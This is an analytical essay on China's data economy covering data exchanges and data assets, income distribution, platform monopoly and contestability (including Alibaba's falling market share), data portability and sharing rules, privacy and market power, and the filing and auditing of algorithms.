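Suppose one bank has 8,000 borrowers and estimates a parameter at 0.30, while another has 2,000 and estimates it at 0.50. The shared model uses 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.34, and neither bank has seen the other's borrower data.

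Zhang and Tian seem too optimistic in thinking that such methods bring the cost of monitoring close to zero. Parameters can reveal information about the underlying records, and a buyer who asks enough narrow questions may be able to work out facts about one person. The methods also don't stop a buyer from reselling the answers.

Buyers who can't see the records can't check them for errors. But before they pay, they can test whether a model trained on the data predicts better. This partly solves data quality, which Huang considers the most important problem.

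### Exchanges and data assets in 2026

Zhang and Tian give these rough figures for turnover from each exchange's founding to the end of 2025:

| Exchange | Founded | Cumulative turnover, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Guiyang | 2015 | under 2 |
| Shanghai | 2021 | about 2 |
| Beijing | 2021 | about 1.5 |
| Shenzhen | 2022 | about 1.5 |
| Zhejiang | 2016 | about 1 |
| East China (Jiangsu) | 2015 | about 0.8 |
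| 40 or so others | 2015–2023 | mostly under 0.1 each |

The estimated total is 10 to 20 billion yuan, but the individual rows add up to roughly 13 billion at most, so the lower end is more plausible. Many of the smaller exchanges have little business, and some have closed.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) is more positive. The commission, which advises the US Congress, reports that official exchanges handled or registered about 20% of data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, and that annual turnover exceeds 1 billion yuan on each of the largest exchanges, including Guiyang, Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. These turnover figures are hard to reconcile with Zhang and Tian's, especially for Guiyang, where they report less than 2 billion yuan over ten years. The commission warns that its sources often mix up annual and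 cumulative totals and may include deals that companies merely registered. Registering a deal is a much smaller service than finding a buyer. The exchanges have probably grown, but it is unclear by how much.

Companies can also put data on their balance sheets, under accounting rules in force since January 2024. According to the commission, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data assets by December 2025, an average of about 28 million. Another 417 unlisted companies had done so by March 2026, and more than 300 of these were local state-owned enterprises. Under the rules, companies initially value data at production cost, which may be far from the market price.

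Some borrowers went further and issued securities backed by data assets, worth 20 billion yuan in total by May 2026. Most relied on other income for repayment. In June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new ones, partly because local governments' financing companies were using them to get around borrowing limits. At least in these cases, the data seem to have served mainly as a way to borrow.

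Demand from AI developers gives sellers a better reason to prepare data. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, reported more than 500 petabytes (500,000 terabytes) of high-quality datasets by September 2025. One criterion in the "AI-Ready" standard his agency promotes is whether a dataset measurably improves a model. A buyer could learn more from such a test than from an exchange listing.

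### Who gets the income

Huang warned the legislators that wealth in the digital economy is highly concentrated and that people's income may not match what they contribute. He asked for better rules for dividing income among the factors of production but offered no formula.

He made a more specific proposal on tax. He wanted China to try domestically the internationally agreed "two-pillar" plan for taxing multinational companies. Regions would share the tax from the largest platforms according to how much business the platforms do in each. If a platform based in Hangzhou does 5% of its business in Guizhou, for example, Guizhou would get part of the tax. A minimum effective rate would stop cities from competing for head offices by cutting taxes. Sharing the tax could help poorer regions, but the money would go to governments, not to the people whose data the platforms use.

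In the Data Twenty, the CCP Central Committee and State Council repeat the 2019 principle of reward by contribution and promise that income distribution will favour those who create value from data. They mention dividends and commissions as ways to share this income, and call for more attention to disadvantaged groups. They also tell officials to "explore" sharing the income from personal, company and public data. This is the closest they come to paying users, but they don't say who would pay, how much, or how users could claim.

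The customer who bought the rice cooker therefore cannot claim payment under either Huang's proposals or the Data Twenty. Wang's property rights would not change this, because he gives sources no share in the processor's property. Zhang and Tian argue that platforms already give users better free services in return, but users have no say over the value of what they receive.

A legal claim might not be worth much anyway. Suppose the marketplace sells a report based on 10 million orders for 1 million yuan and has to pass on 20% of the price. Each order would earn 0.02 yuan, probably less than it costs to send the money. If the government wants users to share in the income, taxing platforms and spending the money on public services looks more practical than paying people per record. Ding also proposes including professionals who represent ordinary users in companies' decision-making, to give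 users some influence over how companies use their data.

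## Data as a barrier to competition, data sharing and checks on algorithms

Data can protect a platform from competitors as well as earn it money. Suppose a marketplace records what millions of shoppers search for and buy, and uses those records to recommend products. Better recommendations attract more shoppers, who attract merchants and leave more records. A newcomer starts with no records, so it has to run a worse service for a while and pay shoppers, usually with coupons, to use it.

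Zhang and Tian see a similar loop inside large platforms, where data, its uses and the company's other assets reinforce one another. The economist Watanabe Mariko (2022), in *Data Governance in China*, adds that platforms use their records to bring users back and keep them away from rival sites.

Additional data bring diminishing returns, though. Suppose 5% of the shoppers who see a rice cooker click on it. A platform can estimate this rate to within about 0.4 percentage points from 10,000 views and to within about 0.04 from a million, an improvement few shoppers would notice. Watanabe cites a 2017 study by Chiou and Tucker, which found that search engines did not get worse when they stored less data. The barrier is probably higher for rarely bought products, since a small platform may have no records of them.

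### Huang's test for monopoly

In his lecture to the legislators, Huang argues that neither of the usual tests for monopoly works for platforms. American officials before the 1980s looked mainly at a company's size, and later ones at whether it harmed consumers, usually by raising prices. His own reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Low prices don't rule out a monopoly. Platforms often serve consumers for free and earn their money from merchants. They may also subsidise users now in order to dominate the market later.
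2. Size doesn't prove a monopoly either. A platform's average costs fall as it grows, so officials who punished size would punish every platform that succeeded.
3. Even a very large platform can face competitors from other industries. Huang's examples are a short-video platform that starts delivering food and a social network that starts a search engine.
4. Regulators should therefore ask how easily a competitor could enter the market and leave it again. Huang takes this idea, contestability, from the American economist William Baumol (1982).
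5. The answer depends on sunk costs, which a newcomer cannot recover when it leaves. Huang counts users and data among them, along with things like business licences.

He had already set out this test in November 2021, when he presented the findings of Peking University's research group on platforms. In *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*, Huang said the group had concluded that monopoly might not be a prominent problem in China's platform economy. The group published its work as a book, *Platform Economy: Innovation, Governance and Prosperity*, in July 2022.

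Baumol's extreme case is a market with no sunk costs. If the only supplier charges too much, a competitor can enter, undercut it, take the profit and leave without losing anything. The threat of this keeps the supplier's prices down even if nobody enters.

Real newcomers do have sunk costs. Here is an invented example for a new marketplace, in millions of yuan:

| | Spent | Recovered on leaving | Sunk |
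|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and servers | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Coupons to win shoppers | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Losses while it collects data | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **700** |

If the newcomer expects the leader to wait two years before cutting its prices, it needs to earn more than 350 million yuan a year to make entry worthwhile. The leader can therefore make roughly that much excess profit without attracting a competitor. If the leader responds after six months, the newcomer needs to earn at an annual rate of 1.4 billion yuan, so the leader is much safer from new competitors.

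This is a serious weakness of the test, because low sunk costs help less if the leading platform can respond quickly. A platform can change its prices within minutes, or it can buy the newcomer. Huang warns of "hunting" acquisitions, in which large platforms buy start-ups and shelve them to get rid of future competitors.

### Alibaba's falling market share

Huang's main evidence that Chinese platforms face real competition is that Alibaba, the e-commerce leader, lost more than half its market share between 2013 and 2020. *Remodeling Digital Platform Economy*, a conference presentation of the group's work by his colleague Shen Yan (2022), reports that the combined share of Alibaba's two marketplaces, Taobao and Tmall, fell from 92% to 42%.

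Alibaba almost certainly had the best shopping data in China in 2013, and it still lost market share. This is good evidence that a lead in data doesn't protect a platform from competition. But it doesn't show that data are a low barrier, because the rivals that gained most were not ordinary newcomers. JD.com and Pinduoduo both had investment from Tencent and access to the users of its messaging app, WeChat, which blocked links to Alibaba's Taobao. They could reach hundreds of millions of people without building their own network. The example supports Huang's point about competition from other industries better than optimism about small start-ups.

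Alibaba also didn't lose data when its market share fell from 92% in 2013 to 42% in 2020. Its sales would rise if the whole market grew more than 2.2-fold, and Chinese online retail grew several times over in those years, so Alibaba was recording more sales than before.

Huang goes further and says the loss shows that Alibaba had not been dominant. This doesn't follow, since a dominant company can lose its position. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing a dominant position by making merchants "choose one of two" platforms. The regulator put Alibaba's share of online retail sales at about 76% in 2015 and 62% in 2019, a much gentler decline than in Shen's figures. The exclusive deals also suggest that Alibaba's managers did not expect data alone to keep merchants loyal.

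Huang contrasts China with the United States, where four platforms have long dominated some industries and rarely enter each other's markets. One explanation he offers is that data and artificial intelligence have raised barriers to entry there. If he is right, the same could happen in China, and market shares from before 2020 are weak evidence of whether it has.

### Opening up platforms without breaking them up

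Even where regulators find a monopoly, Huang would rather reduce newcomers' sunk costs than split the company. He suggests connecting platforms if users are the main barrier to entry, and data portability or some form of data sharing if the main barrier is data. He doesn't specify who would have to consent or pay, so the table's entries on those points are based on existing rules and on how each remedy would have to work.

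| Remedy | What moves | Who consents | Who pays | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting platforms | Links, messages or payments, and the users who follow them | The platforms, unless a regulator orders it; users decide whether to click | Each platform adapts its own systems | Rivals use the leader's traffic for free; small platforms lose users to large ones |
| Data portability | A copy of one user's data | The user | Mostly the platform that holds the data | Few users bother; the copy includes other people's data |
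| Sharing between platforms | Many users' records, or a model trained on them | The platform, and the users if the data are personal | The recipient, if the holder is to earn a return | Leaks; less reason to collect data; rivals use shared data to coordinate prices |

Huang compares connected platforms to telephone networks, whose customers can call people on any network. Chinese rules have required dominant telecoms operators to connect with others since 2000. But a call between two networks is useful to the customers of both, while a link from one marketplace to another may only send the first marketplace's customer to a competitor. Phone companies also pay each other for carrying calls.

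Officials tried something similar with platforms in 2021. As Watanabe describes, the industry ministry told companies in July to stop blocking each other's links, and officials gave Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and TikTok's owner until 17 September to submit plans for opening up. Progress was slow, and Taobao did not start making WeChat Pay available to all its merchants until September 2024.

In *The Rule of Law Approach to the Optimal Allocation of Data Element* (2022), the legal scholars Chen Bing and Lin Siyu expect connecting platforms to benefit merchants and smaller platforms and to hurt large ones. Consumers could switch more easily, but more companies would hold their data, so those who care a lot about privacy might be worse off. Chen and Lin therefore want to compensate platforms that open up, and to proceed gradually instead of ordering everything to be connected at once. This seems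 sensible, although compensation is hard to set when nobody agrees on what the data are worth.

The law on portability has become more specific. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 stated the right only in principle. Since January 2025, the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations have required a company to let another company obtain a person's data at that person's request if four conditions hold:

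- the company can verify who is asking
- the person consented to provide the data, or the company collected them under a contract
- the transfer is technically feasible
- it does not harm anyone else's lawful rights

The company can charge only for requests that are clearly excessive. The fourth condition could make it hard to move chats and contact lists, because they contain other people's data. Merchants that are companies have no personal information of their own to move, but the regulations also forbid large platforms from restricting, without a good reason, users' access to data they generate there. A merchant could try to rely on this rule.

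Chinese law has no general duty to share data with competitors. Chen and Lin point out that a company that wants to force a rival to open its data under the Anti-Monopoly Law must first show that the rival is dominant. Since October 2025, the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden companies to bypass technical protections to take data that others lawfully hold, if this harms the holder and disrupts competition. Sharing therefore remains mostly voluntary, and the leading company has the least reason to share its data.

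Huang insists that platforms should still earn a return on their investment and accepts that large ones will keep some advantage, but he doesn't propose a price for access to their data. The payment schedule may matter as much as the price. In the example above, the newcomer loses 200 million yuan while it collects data. Paying 8 million a month for access would cost nearly as much over two years, but a newcomer that gave up after three months would lose only 24 million. A monthly fee could make the market more contestable and still pay the platform for its data.

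Huang's reluctance to break up platforms makes sense for their user networks, because splitting a network makes it less useful. The argument is less convincing for data, which are non-rival, so both halves of a divided company could keep a full copy if privacy law allowed it.

### Do privacy rules help or hurt competition?

Huang treats monopoly and privacy as separate problems. Tang Yaojia, Li Yuxin and Wang Luona (2026) argue in *The Relative Market Power of Digital Platforms and Consumer Privacy* that market power is the root cause of harm to privacy. In their model, two marketplaces compete for shoppers and merchants, charging merchants commission and shoppers nothing. Collecting more data produces better matches but reduces shoppers' privacy, so a platform that collects too much loses users, unless they are reluctant to leave.

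Each platform collects data up to the point where:

c′ − v′ = (λm′ + n′) / 2, with λ = (t_b − n) / (m − t_s)

Here c′ is the privacy harm to a shopper from one more unit of data, and v′ is the benefit from a more personal service. m is the chance that a recommendation leads to a sale, n is what a shopper gains from a match, and m′ and n′ are how much m and n rise with one more unit of data. t_b and t_s measure how reluctant shoppers and merchants are to switch platforms. Society does best when λ = 1, so platforms collect too much data when λ is above 1.

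In an invented example with two competing platforms, m = 0.9, n = 0.1 and t_s = 0.6 stay fixed while t_b changes. If t_b is 0.35, λ is 0.83 and the platforms collect too little data. If t_b rises to 0.5, λ is 1.33 and they collect too much. A fall in the leader's market share is therefore little reassurance about privacy if the remaining users feel unable to leave.

Tang and colleagues would use competition law to ban dominant platforms from collecting too much data. Germany's competition authority took this approach against Facebook in 2019, but Tang and colleagues say it is still uncertain whether China's should. They think privacy should be weighed against other interests, because rules that considered only consumers would lead platforms to collect too little data. Like Huang, they favour data portability and links between platforms.

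They also find that platforms would collect the right amount if they paid users for data. But the payment in their model is m + n − t_b − t_s, which is −0.1 in the second example, so shoppers would pay the platform. Users therefore receive no money for their data when platforms have the most power over them. Another awkward result is that capping merchants' commissions leads platforms to collect more data.

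The model has no newcomers, so it can't show whether contestability would solve the problem. It also assumes, optimistically, that shoppers know how much data each platform takes.

Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, worried in a 2021 Taipei Times column that strict privacy rules would protect incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance systems that smaller rivals cannot. She thought even data portability could discourage newcomers, because they too would have to build systems for transferring data. Her example was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which grew by learning what users like. She argued that stricter rules would have made it impossible for the company to gather enough data to challenge the incumbents.

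"Impossible" is probably too strong, since ByteDance learned a great deal from what people watched in its own apps, and many users might have consented to that. But her general point about costs is plausible. It is a better argument against strict rules for everyone than against Tang and colleagues' ban, which would apply only to dominant platforms. Regulators could treat portability the same way, requiring large platforms to send data and allowing small ones just to receive them.

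### Filing and auditing algorithms

Huang includes algorithms in data governance because they determine what a platform does with its records. Merchants and consumers usually can't tell whether an algorithm treats them fairly, and regulators find it difficult too. Fu Lin's *Abuse of Platform Algorithms and Its Antitrust Regulation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives examples of abuse, such as charging customers different prices for the same product and ranking the platform's own goods first.

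Huang proposes three levels of control. Companies would manage their own compliance and adopt ethical guidelines. They would also file their algorithms with regulators, so that at least the regulators could see how the algorithms work. Regulators, or third parties they appoint, would carry out audits on a schedule or at other times, including after complaints from other businesses.

He credits the idea of an audit to the Peking University group and cites a chapter on data governance by Shen Yan and Zhang Junni in its 2022 book. Shen also published an article on the subject that year in the China Economic Journal, in the same issue as Huang's assessment of the regulatory campaign. Her Peking University profile lists her as "Ant Chair Professor", apparently after Ant Group, which is relevant to her writing on platform regulation.

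An audit could test for price discrimination by creating pairs of accounts that differ in only one respect, such as how often they have been used to buy before, and comparing the prices offered to each. Fu Ranran (2023) describes the wider audit process in *The Conception of Algorithm Audit in Big Data Era*. Auditors would draw up a plan, assess the risks, check the facts against set standards and publish a report. Officials would then hold those responsible to account, and auditors would follow up.

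China already had a filing system for algorithms when Huang spoke. Under rules on recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch. They report the algorithm's type and purpose and submit a self-assessment. The criterion for filing reflects political concerns more than economic ones, but officials have applied it broadly. Their first published list of filed algorithms, in August 2022, included the one that assigns orders to riders for the delivery company Meituan.

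An audit can show how an algorithm affects people, while a filing contains only the company's own description of it. The rules let regulators inspect algorithms but don't require regular outside audits of fairness. The nearest equivalent is a set of rules on personal information audits, in force since May 2025. Companies that handle the data of more than 10 million people must conduct an audit at least every two years, and regulators can order an outside audit after a serious incident. These audits cover automated decisions, but they check compliance with privacy law, and companies can do the regular ones themselves.

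A merchant who suspects that a marketplace is pushing its products down the search results can complain, but neither set of rules gives the merchant a right to an audit. *Algorithm Audits of Digital Platforms* (2025), from a Nanjing Audit University journal, says China still needs to settle the legal status of algorithm audits and the professional standards for them. It recommends that state auditors take the lead, companies' internal auditors do daily checks, and outside firms certify the results.
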